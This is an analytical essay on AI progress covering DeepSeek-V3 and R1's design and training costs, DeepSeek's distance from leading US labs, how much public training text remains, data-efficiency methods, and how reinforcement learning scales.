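V3 is a Transformer with four main changes, which DeepSeek describes in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

The most important of V3's design choices is its mixture of experts. In a dense Transformer, every token passes through all the parameters. Most of V3's layers instead contain 256 small networks, called experts, plus one shared expert that processes every token. A router scores the 256 experts for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. V3 therefore has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. The compute saved at equal capability is smaller than the ratio of those two numbers, because a dense model with 671 billion parameters would probably perform better than V3.

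If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, the chips that hold them become a bottleneck. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert's score a small adjustable bonus, which falls when the expert receives too many tokens. In a test on a 229-billion-parameter model, replacing the penalty with this bonus raised the score on school mathematics problems from 70.7% to 74.5%, though the MMLU score fell by about a point.

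V3 also needs less memory for attention, the part of a Transformer that compares tokens. While generating text, a model stores numbers about all the earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. A standard design with V3's 128 attention heads would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores 576: a compressed summary of 512 numbers and another 64 for token order. Unpacking the summary takes extra arithmetic, but the smaller memory makes long answers cheaper to generate.

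DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles their speed. To limit rounding errors, it scaled the numbers in small groups and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

The fourth change was to train V3 to predict the next two tokens instead of one. In DeepSeek's tests this improved most benchmark scores, and the larger test model went from 44.5% to 53.7% on a set of programming problems. Its error in predicting ordinary text hardly changed, so a study that measures progress by that error, like the one behind the 3x figure, would not have captured the gain. The second prediction also speeds up text generation, because it is usable 85% to 90% of the time.

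| Change | Saving | Does it lower training FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 18x less arithmetic per token than a dense model of the same size | Yes |
| Compressed attention memory | 57x less memory per token than standard attention | No |
| 8-bit arithmetic | Up to 2x faster multiplication | No, but it lowers the cost of each operation |
| Predicting two tokens | 1.8x faster writing | Only by making the model better for the same compute |

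### Why the gap with Llama is not a yearly rate

With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, V3's training compute was

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) compares this figure with the chip time that DeepSeek reported. The two are consistent if the chips ran at about 23% of their peak speed. That is low, but the model's experts are on different chips, and moving tokens between them takes a lot of time. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated its costs, and was more puzzled by why the run had been so expensive.

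Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 11.5 times as much as V3. When DeepSeek tested both models before post-training, V3 did better on most benchmarks, scoring 61.6% against Llama's 49.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Llama was slightly better at predicting a standard collection of text. V3's training was therefore more than 11.5 times as efficient as Llama's when measured by mathematics, but slightly less than 11.5 times when measured by text prediction.

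Most of the 11.5-fold saving from Llama 3.1 to DeepSeek-V3 reflects a difference between two developers' methods at about the same time, because DeepSeek had already used mixture of experts and compressed attention memory in V2, which came out before Llama 3.1. The saving therefore doesn't measure how quickly the best methods were improving. Treating it as progress over the roughly five months between the two releases would give 11.5^(12/5), or about 350x a year, which is far above even Scher's catch-up estimate. An 11.5-fold saving equals 21 months of progress at 4x a year, or 13 months at 10x a year, and Meta's methods may have been that far behind DeepSeek's.

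### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

To make R1, DeepSeek trained V3 further on problems whose answers a program can check. As *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains, the model writes 16 answers to the same question. In mathematics, a program compares each final result with the known solution, and in programming it runs the code on test cases. Each answer earns a reward r, which gives equal weight to being correct and to following the required format. The program then works out how much better or worse each answer is than the rest of its group:

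advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. If all 16 answers follow the format but only 4 are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58.

An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second model of similar size to estimate how much reward to expect. DeepSeek's method uses the group average instead, so it doesn't need a second model. DeepSeek's method only works if the model sometimes succeeds, because if all 16 answers in a group are wrong, none scores above the average. This is one reason Epoch AI considers getting a strong base model to be most of the difficulty in building a system like R1.

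DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning to V3 without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. This produced R1-Zero, which improved from 15.6% to 77.9% during training on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek fixed this with about 800,000 training examples and more reinforcement learning, and the final R1 scored 79.8%. Part of the improvement comes from writing much longer answers, which moves some of the compute from training to use.

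### What the cost figures include

DeepSeek used 2.788 million hours of Nvidia H800 chip time to train V3, which comes to $5.576 million at its assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek says in its technical report that this excludes earlier research and experiments. As a rental price for one run, it also leaves out researchers' salaries and the cost of buying the chips. The figure doesn't seem to include the full cost of post-training either. DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly with output from an early R1-type model, but it counted only 5,000 chip-hours for V3's post-training, far fewer than it later reported for R1-Zero alone.

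In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei cites unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of this generation, worth around $1 billion. V3's final run used 2,048 chips for less than two months, so if the reports are right, it occupied about 4% of the company's chips. Renting all 50,000 for a year at $2 per chip per hour would cost $876 million, or 157 times the headline figure. A fair comparison for that figure is the cost of the final run of a similar American model. Amodei puts the cost of training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, which is more than V3 cost but far less than the billions some commentators had in mind.

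DeepSeek published R1's training cost later in 2025, in an updated version of its paper. Training R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 H800s, and training R1 took another 80 hours on the same number. Preparing training examples added 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour, which is 5% of V3's cost. This excludes the cost of training V3, which R1 was built on.

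Before DeepSeek disclosed the cost, Epoch AI had estimated it at about $1 million. The estimate was within a factor of four, but partly by luck. Epoch AI assumed the model would generate about 524 million answers during the main stage of reinforcement learning, while the settings DeepSeek later published imply about 5 million. Each answer must therefore have cost around 20 times what Epoch AI expected. Outside estimates of post-training compute are likely to contain errors like this, even when the total cost looks reasonable.

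### A break, a point on the trend or a copy?

Some early commentators saw the releases as a break with the past. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggests that American restrictions on chip sales may have sped up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. Amodei disagrees because he thinks DeepSeek had perhaps a third to a half as many chips as the major American companies, which he considers too many for the restrictions to explain its inventions.

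He thought V3 was roughly in line with his estimated trend of 4x a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, so he expected an equally good model to cost 3 to 4 times less to train by then. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by a gap equivalent to about 2x in compute. He therefore expected a model like V3 to cost up to 8 times less than Sonnet, and thought DeepSeek had at best matched that reduction.

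Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek and wrote the essay to defend export controls, but his argument largely holds at other assumed rates. If "a few tens of millions" means $30 million to $50 million, Sonnet cost 5 to 9 times as much as V3. The same calculation gives an expected ratio of about 5 to 6 at 3x a year, 6 to 8 at 4x, and 11 to 20 at 10x. V3 may therefore have been cheaper than expected at 3x or 4x a year, but by a factor of two at most, and it was more expensive than expected at 10x. The comparison can't show which rate is right, because the 2x is a guess, Sonnet's exact cost is secret, and dollar costs also depend on chip prices.

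Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion from the technical details. It attributed V3's advantage over the Llama models to ordinary algorithmic progress and said that most of the techniques involved were developed gradually during 2024. It estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American laboratories.

Another reading is that DeepSeek quickly reproduced ideas that other laboratories already had. R1 came four months after o1, and Amodei describes it as essentially a replication. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) mentions media reports that OpenAI researchers suspected DeepSeek of learning directly from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek acknowledges that V3's training data included web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but says it did not add such text deliberately.

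Copying cannot fully explain R1, because OpenAI kept o1's training method secret and DeepSeek had to work out its own. DeepSeek had introduced the group-based method before o1 appeared, and it released an early version of R1, R1-Lite, only ten weeks after o1. It seems more likely that DeepSeek was already working in this direction and learned from o1 that the approach would work. This is compatible with Amodei's reading, since a company can stay on the trend partly by reproducing what others have found. In either case, R1 is better evidence of how quickly followers catch up than of the pace at the frontier.

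### What happened next

DeepSeek has still not overtaken its rivals, which suggests that it did not find a way to improve much faster than they do. Its next major model, V4, appeared as a preview in April 2026, 16 months after V3. DeepSeek estimates in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that the larger version, V4 Pro, trails the best models by three to six months on reasoning.

The *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), from NIST, the US government's standards agency, estimates a larger gap of about eight months and rates V4 Pro as similar to GPT-5. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, it looked only about two months behind. The gap was clearest on tests that are not public. On tasks that involve rewriting programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%, while on one mathematics test they scored 97% and 100%. NIST's estimate deserves more weight because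 its evaluators chose the full set of tests in advance.

| Source | Date | DeepSeek's distance from the best American models |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2025 | 7 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI | January 2025 | About 6 months |
| DeepSeek | April 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| NIST | May 2026 | About 8 months |

These estimates use different methods, so small changes between them mean little. But the outside estimates don't show DeepSeek closing the gap with the frontier, as it should have if V3 had started a faster trend. If the gap stayed about the same, DeepSeek improved at roughly the same rate as the frontier.

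DeepSeek may have done so with less growth in compute. V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 3 times V3's total. If the largest models elsewhere kept growing 5x a year, the rate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, their training compute rose about 8.5-fold over the same 16 months. DeepSeek would then have had to make up a factor of almost 3 in other ways, such as better methods, more post-training or other companies' published ideas. This is a rough inference, since the leading companies don't disclose their training compute.

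The smaller V4 model, V4 Flash, gives more direct evidence of better efficiency. It took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a quarter less than V3. Before post-training, it beat V3.2, an improved version of V3, on most of DeepSeek's internal benchmarks. That shows continued progress but not its rate, because nobody knows how much compute V3's methods would have needed to match V4 Flash. Many of V4's other savings come when people use the model. With a million-token input, V4 Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic per token as V3.2 and 10% as much attention memory.

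DeepSeek's price advantage was also less of a breakthrough than it first seemed. R1 cost $2.20 per million output tokens and o1 cost $60, a gap Epoch AI attributed mostly to OpenAI's high profit margins. By 2026, NIST could find a small American model, GPT-5.4 mini, that about matched the overall capability of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, by up to 53%, and more expensive on the other two, by up to 41%.

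DeepSeek released the official version of V4 Pro in August 2026, and AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) described it as an attempt to regain ground from rivals within China. DeepSeek's release list (2026) shows two versions of a smaller model, V4.1 Flash, in September and October, but no new flagship by mid-November. OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile moved on to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so the eight-month gap that NIST measured in the spring has probably not narrowed.

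## Can models learn more from limited data?

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and, 16 months later, V4 Pro on 33 trillion, an increase of about 1.8x a year. The amount of text people write grows much more slowly. Eventually developers will have to reuse the text they have, find other kinds of data, or get models to learn more from each token. Most forecasting models assume there will always be enough training data.

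### Two kinds of efficiency

The scaling law that Ho and colleagues started from in their 2024 study is the one in DeepMind's Chinchilla paper:

L = E + a / N^α + b / D^β

E remains even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from having too few parameters (N), and the third is the error from having too few training tokens (D). The constants a and b set the size of these two errors, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. DeepMind's fit gave an α of 0.34 and a β of 0.28, so doubling the parameters cuts the second term by 21% and doubling the training tokens cuts the third by 18%.

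Compute efficiency means reaching a given loss with fewer FLOP, and data efficiency means reaching it with fewer tokens. Researchers measure data efficiency by estimating how much text an ordinary method would need to match a new one. If the new method uses 200 million tokens and the ordinary one would need 800 million, the gain is 4x. Improving one kind of efficiency can worsen the other. A method that needs a third of the text but 100 times the compute would reduce algorithmic efficiency as forecasters define it. It would be useless to a developer with plenty of text but might be very valuable to one who had run out.

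The Chinchilla balance is roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, with the number of parameters and the number of tokens each growing as the square root of compute. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite a figure of 4x a year for growth in training compute, which calls for twice as much text every year. If compute grows 5x a year, developers need 2.2 times as much text every year.

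### How much text is left

The usual estimate of the supply comes from Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, which papers were still citing in 2026. They put the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The figure excludes text too poor to train on and allows for several passes over the rest. They expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 (80% interval). With the Chinchilla balance, the stock would be enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which they expected in 2028.

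In 2022, they first estimated that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They moved the date later after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than books and scientific papers, and that models can train on the same text several times with little harm.

V4 Pro's 33 trillion tokens are about a ninth of the central estimate of 300 trillion. If the largest training sets double every year from there, they will reach the low estimate in late 2027, the central one in mid-2029 and the high one in early 2031. This calculation is rough because it starts from one company's model, and part of that model's data may be repeated or written by AI.

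Developers could use less data by training larger models. Many train smaller models on more text than the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Llama 3 70B was trained on ten times the recommended number of tokens per parameter, so it used about 3.2 times (√10) as much text as a model with the recommended ratio and the same training compute. Returning to that ratio would offset more than a year and a half of growth in training data, but the models would cost more to use.

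Developers could also keep the text fixed and enlarge only the model. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this can help at most as much as another 100x in compute, and the formula shows roughly why. If both exponents are about 0.3, the second and third terms are equal at the best balance of model size and text, so an infinitely large model would halve their sum by removing one of them. Halving it by growing the model and the text together would take ten times as much of each, and so 100 times the compute. At 5x a year, compute grows that much in less than three years.

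The supply of new text grows too slowly to close the gap. Kim and colleagues cite growth in web text of 3% a year, and Epoch AI's director Jaime Sevilla put it at 7% in Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* Once developers have used up the stock, data efficiency would have to almost double every year for balanced scaling to continue, unless they find other data. Ignoring new writing, that is a 32x gain over five years if compute grows 4x a year, and 56x if it grows 5x.

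### Repeating text

The simplest remedy is to train on the same text again. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues estimated how much each further pass, or epoch, is worth. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, give the formula as

D′ = U + U · R · (1 − e^(−(k−1)/R))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, k is the number of passes, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect. R sets how quickly repetition becomes less useful, and Muennighoff and colleagues estimate it at about 15. Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the original text, ten are worth 7.8 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times. The 300 trillion tokens already include a gain of 2x to 5x from repetition, so a forecaster can't add the benefit of the first four passes again.

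The formula overestimates how well large models perform when text is repeated, because it doesn't account for the harm repetition can do. A model that sees the same text too often memorises it and gets worse at predicting other text. Muennighoff and colleagues knew this and removed most such runs before fitting their curve. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a separate penalty for overfitting, which sets in faster for larger models. The Chinchilla formula implies that a shortage of text harms models of all sizes equally, but *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the harm grows with model size. Enlarging the model on a fixed stock of text may therefore gain less than the 100x above.

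Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited compute. With the standard recipe, adding parameters or passes over the text eventually made the results worse, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. They fixed this with much stronger weight decay, a setting that discourages memorising by pulling parameters toward zero during training. The best value for the largest models was 30 times the usual one. Larger models then always did better, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did as well as the standard recipe would have done with 2.09 times as much text.

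They did better still by training several models separately and averaging their predictions. Five models of 1.4 billion parameters each gave a gain of 3.75x. The paper's headline figure of 5.17x is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models. Running five models takes five times as much compute as running one, but much of this extra compute may be avoidable. When Kim and colleagues trained a single small model on the output of eight, the small model kept 83% of the improvement.

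The extra training compute is harder to avoid. If each of the five models went over the text 16 times, as the paper's tuning rule suggests, training them took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total. That is about 11,000 times what one pass with a Chinchilla-sized model would take, and compute growing at 5x a year needs almost six years to increase by that factor. A developer who has only just run out of text will have a few times more compute than the text requires, so gains of this kind would arrive gradually.

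In another experiment, Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens beat one trained on 73 billion, which they report as a 17.5x gain in data efficiency. But the larger run used another team's original settings. On the smaller dataset, reducing the batch size (the amount of text processed between updates) alone raised the average score from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the other changes raised it to 40.6%. A smaller batch size might also have improved the larger run, so 17.5x probably overstates the method's own contribution.

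### Diffusion language models

Standard language models predict each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model trains on passages with a random share of the tokens hidden, and learns to fill in the gaps using the text on both sides. Each pass over the training data hides different tokens, so the model has new predictions to make when it sees the same passage again.

Prabhudesai and colleagues trained 100 models of each type on 25 million to 100 million tokens. With 100 million, the best standard model reached an error of 3.71 after 50 passes over the data, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens roughly matched a standard model trained on three times as many. Ni, Liu and colleagues estimate that diffusion models need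 over 100 times as much training compute as standard models to reach their full potential. Diffusion models also need 16 to 4,700 times as much arithmetic to generate text, depending on its length.

The advantage may have little to do with diffusion. Both teams trained the standard models with ordinary weight decay, which is too weak for so many passes. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 million tokens with models of 257 million parameters. With ordinary weight decay, the diffusion model had a clearly lower error, 3.60 against 3.88. Strong weight decay reduced the standard model's error to 3.42 and the diffusion model's to 3.48. These results are about equal, because the method of scoring diffusion models slightly overstates their error. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) also traces most of the benefit to the random hiding of tokens, which standard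 models can use too. Xu and colleagues tried this by training standard models on both clean and masked text. When added to strong weight decay, it helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much data, but required two forward passes per training step instead of one.

In the largest of these tests, Ni and colleagues trained a diffusion model and a standard model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens, nearly all of them Python code. The diffusion model overtook the standard one on coding tests. The standard model again had ordinary weight decay, so it is unclear whether the diffusion model would still lead in a fairer comparison.

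It's also unclear when diffusion would become worthwhile at the frontier. Prabhudesai and colleagues fitted a law in which the compute needed for diffusion to take the lead grows slightly faster than the square of the amount of text. Extended to 300 trillion tokens, the law gives about 6 × 10³³ FLOP, over 100,000 times what a balanced run on that much text would use. But for 10 billion tokens, it puts the crossover at about 70 times the compute of the entire run in which Ni and colleagues observed it. An extrapolation across six orders of magnitude is unreliable and could be too high or too low.

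### An open contest

Since February 2026, the research company Q Labs has run a public contest in learning from limited data, *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). Everyone gets the same 100 million tokens of web text, and the entry with the lowest error on unseen text wins. One track limits entries to an hour on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and another has almost no limit on computing power.

Both tracks started from an error of 3.402. By late April, contestants had reduced it to 3.195 in the one-hour track and 3.001 in the unlimited one, so about half of the improvement needed hardly any extra compute. The unlimited record used 32 chips for 68 hours, which Q Labs puts at over 20,000 times the compute of a single ordinary pass over the text.

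Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, lowered the error to 2.987. They save a copy of the model every two passes, train each new copy partly to imitate the one before, and combine the predictions of the copies that complement each other best. They report a 12.9x gain in data efficiency after 960 passes in total, but 256 passes had already given about 12x. Using the combined model requires running many copies for every token, though eight give most of the benefit.

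The 12.9x and the 3.75x from Kim and colleagues are measured against different baselines. Kim and colleagues compared their method with a recipe that already repeated the text as often as was useful. The contest compares entries with nanochat, the small open-source model that Byrnes used as a check. With the *q0* model, ordinary training for four passes instead of one, which developers short of text would do anyway, lowered the error from 3.80 to 3.37. That is more than half of the total reduction to 2.987.

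| Study | Different tokens | Gain in data efficiency | Compared with | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (2025), one model | 200 million | 2.1x | Tuned repetition | A larger model |
| Kim and colleagues (2025), five models | 200 million | 3.75x | Tuned repetition | Five large models to train and run |
| Ni and colleagues | 0.5 billion | 3x | Weakly regularised standard model | Over 100x training compute |
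| Xu and colleagues | 200–400 million | 1.3x | Strong weight decay | A second forward pass per step |
| Mandal and colleagues | 100 million | 12.9x | Nanochat | 960 passes and many copies to run |

Q Labs calls it an open question whether the winning techniques work at larger scales. The stock of public text is three million times the size of the contest's dataset.

### Text written by AI

Developers can also have a model write more training text. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues thought this had reliably helped only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding, where results are often easy to check. Later work suggests it can also help with ordinary web text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times in the style of an encyclopedia. They trained a 300-million-parameter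 model on both the originals and the rewrites. This smaller model predicted ordinary web text as well as if it had been trained on 1.48 times as many real tokens, and the gain had almost levelled off by 32 rewrites.

Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long text raised the gain to 1.64x. Keeping the document whole and inserting explanations of how each part leads to the next raised it to 1.80x. This benefit added to the one from combining several models. Writing 32 versions of everything took roughly ten times as much compute as training the same small model on the real text alone.

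But Llama had been trained on trillions of tokens, so some of its knowledge may have reached the small model through the rewrites, a form of distillation that isn't available to frontier developers. Kim and colleagues argue that distillation doesn't explain all of the gain, and their 2025 paper supports this. In it, a model trained on a mixture of real text and the output of an equally large model outperformed that other model. The real text matters because training on AI output alone can make models worse. These experiments don't show how much synthetic text would help a model already trained on most of the web.

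### The comparison with children

By a common estimate, a child hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13. V4 Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, equivalent to about 26 trillion English words, or 260,000 times as many. People often take this gap as proof that learning can be far more data-efficient.

The true gap is smaller, because children also learn from what they see and do. Villalobos and colleagues count a second of video as roughly 30 tokens. At that rate, a child who sees for 13 hours a day takes in about 6.7 billion tokens in 13 years, and V4 Pro's training set is only about 5,000 times larger. The conversion is crude, and it leaves out touch, other people's corrections and whatever evolution built into the brain. The model also learns far more facts, in far more languages, than any child.

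Slowrun's dataset is about 80 million words, so its entries learn from roughly as much language as a child does. Mandal and colleagues' best result on a set of fairly easy school science questions was 49%, where guessing would give about 25%. Most 13-year-olds would probably do better. Models clearly have room to improve, but the comparison doesn't show how much of that improvement is possible for a model trained only on text, or how soon it could happen.

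### What gains to expect

A gain of 2x over well-tuned repetition seems fairly safe to assume, because it needs only a larger model with stronger weight decay and has been measured directly. The high end of the range, about 9x, comes from multiplying the extrapolated 5.17x from combined models by 1.80x from synthetic text. This assumes that the two gains combine fully, hold at 300 trillion tokens and are affordable for developers. The largest of these experiments used 10 billion unique tokens, 30,000 times fewer, so the lower half of the range is more likely.

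If data needs double every year, a gain of 2x to 9x covers one to three years of growth. With the stock of text running out around 2029, balanced scaling could continue until sometime between 2030 and 2032. Continuing for five years after the text runs out would take a gain of 32x or more, which none of these methods has reached. The rest would have to come from better methods or from data other than web text, such as a model's own attempts at problems with checkable answers. Better methods are plausible because few people worked on the problem while text was plentiful.

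## How much can reinforcement learning and post-training still improve?

Since 2024, developers have trained models heavily with reinforcement learning of the kind that produced DeepSeek's R1. The model attempts a problem, a checker scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The updated model makes the next round of attempts, so the training data changes as the model improves.

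The score usually applies to the whole attempt. If a 10,000-token proof fails because of one wrong step, training makes the correct steps less likely too. The correct steps become more likely only over many attempts, because they appear more often in the successful ones.

### How much one score can teach

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord quantified this weakness in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. He measures the information available to the model in bits, where the result of a fair coin toss is one bit. In pretraining, the model predicts each token and then sees the right one. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but the model can already guess much of what comes next. Ord estimates that each token provides about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining.

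A pass-or-fail score offers much less. If the model succeeds with probability p, the score carries

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.81 at 25% and only 0.08 at 1%. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem, each 10,000 tokens long, and succeeds a quarter of the time. The 16 scores carry 13 bits in total. Pretraining on the same 160,000 tokens would offer about 480,000 bits, or 37,000 times as many. On tasks that take a million tokens, which Ord thinks is realistic for long software projects, the ratio is at least 3 million.

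These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns that they may matter less than they appear to. It is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded, but seldom useful to know the exact wording of a web comment. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, was trained on roughly 5 million scored answers, which carried at most 5 million bits (about 0.6 megabytes), while the pretraining of V3 offered some 44 trillion bits. Training on those answers still raised R1-Zero's AIME score about fivefold.

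Ord's explanation is that reinforcement learning makes a model very good at the tasks it trains on but adds little elsewhere. The evidence partly supports him. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

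A fixed disadvantage also wouldn't make progress slow down. If every lesson takes 37,000 times as much compute, the curve of performance against the logarithm of compute moves to the right but keeps its slope. The slope falls only if lessons need more compute as training goes on, which happens when attempts get longer. If the length of each attempt grows in proportion to the number already made, total compute grows with the square of that number, and the bits gained per FLOP are inversely proportional to the square root of compute. The information argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect slow progress on month-long projects than on exam questions.

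### The S-shaped curve

For pretraining, developers can predict the result of a large run from small ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to make the same thing possible for reinforcement learning. Their experiments, most of them done at Meta, used more than 400,000 hours of Nvidia GB200 chip time. They trained mainly a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems, and held back 1,000 of the problems to measure its pass rate. They fitted the results to an S-shaped curve:

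R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C hours of chip time, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. When B is 2, close to the value for their best recipe, a model makes 90% of the possible gain by 3 times C_mid and 99% by 10 times C_mid. More compute after that adds almost nothing unless the developer can raise the ceiling.

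Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000, and the later results followed the prediction closely. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours held up to 45,000. These extrapolations cover a factor of two to three, but forecasters of frontier models often need to look ahead by a factor of 100 or more.

Khatri and colleagues also compared design choices to see which ones raised the ceiling and which only helped the model approach it faster.

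| Choice | Ceiling | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | No clear gain |
| Newer formula for turning scores into weight updates | Much higher | Faster |
| Longer answers (from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens) | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches of problems | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger model | Much higher | Passed the small model's result with a sixth of the compute |
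| Writing new attempts without waiting for each update | About the same | Much faster |
| Different ways of averaging and normalising scores | Little change | Some gain |

Several of these benefits overlap. When Khatri and colleagues undid one choice at a time in their finished recipe, most versions approached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they improved. With the other choices in place, even the arithmetic fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although it still helped the larger one. Some methods that looked better in short runs fell behind in long ones, so a laboratory that compares methods only in short runs may choose the wrong one.

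Changes that raise the performance ceiling don't fit the usual definition of algorithmic efficiency. If the old recipe can't pass 0.52 with any amount of compute, the compute saved by a new recipe that reaches 0.61 is infinite. A forecast that expresses all progress as a yearly multiple of compute can't properly include such a change.

### Newer results

Research from 2026 suggests that how much reinforcement learning can improve a model depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining. Cheng and colleagues let models try each problem up to 1,024 times. After reinforcement learning, the models usually did better on the first try but often solved fewer problems within 1,024 tries than before, because the training had narrowed the range of strategies they tried. On a sample of 240 questions, the average number of different strategies in the Qwen model's answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

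There were exceptions. On BoxNet, a task the Qwen model rarely solved at first, training raised success from 3.8% to 9.9% with one try and from 34% to 51% with 1,024 tries. About 13% of the trained model's answers to the 240 questions used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 answers from the original model. The original model might have produced some of those strategies with more tries, so the result doesn't show that training created them.

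*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) tested the link between pretraining and reinforcement learning in models that first learned chess from human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. Longer pretraining kept helping when the models were allowed many tries at each problem. Developers who stop improving pretraining may therefore also gain less from reinforcement learning.

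Longer extrapolations are possible in at least some settings. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small networks at Google DeepMind to play two video games, and predicted results with up to 100 times more compute. Raw game scores were hard to extrapolate, so they rated the networks against one another with Elo scores, as in chess. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 224 points in one game and 241 in the other, enough for the stronger network to win nearly 80% of the time. They don't expect every task to have such a scaling law. In one of the games, the best model size stopped rising steadily with compute over part of the range. The networks were also far simpler than language models, for which Cheng and colleagues found that the accuracy of such predictions varies with the training problems and the skill being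 tested.

### Where further gains could come from

Developers could get more training signal from each attempt by scoring its steps separately. If a checker marks 20 steps of a solution, the scores can carry up to 20 bits instead of one. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes a trade-off between a single score at the end, which takes little compute but gives a weak signal, and a second model that judges the intermediate steps, which takes more compute. For a model with N parameters, writing a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes about 6N. A judge of the same size that reads each attempt once adds another 2N, or a quarter of that total. Denser scores would be worthwhile if they improved learning by more than a quarter, but a judge that reasons at length before each verdict could use as much compute as the attempts themselves. Khatri and colleagues left denser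 scores to future work.

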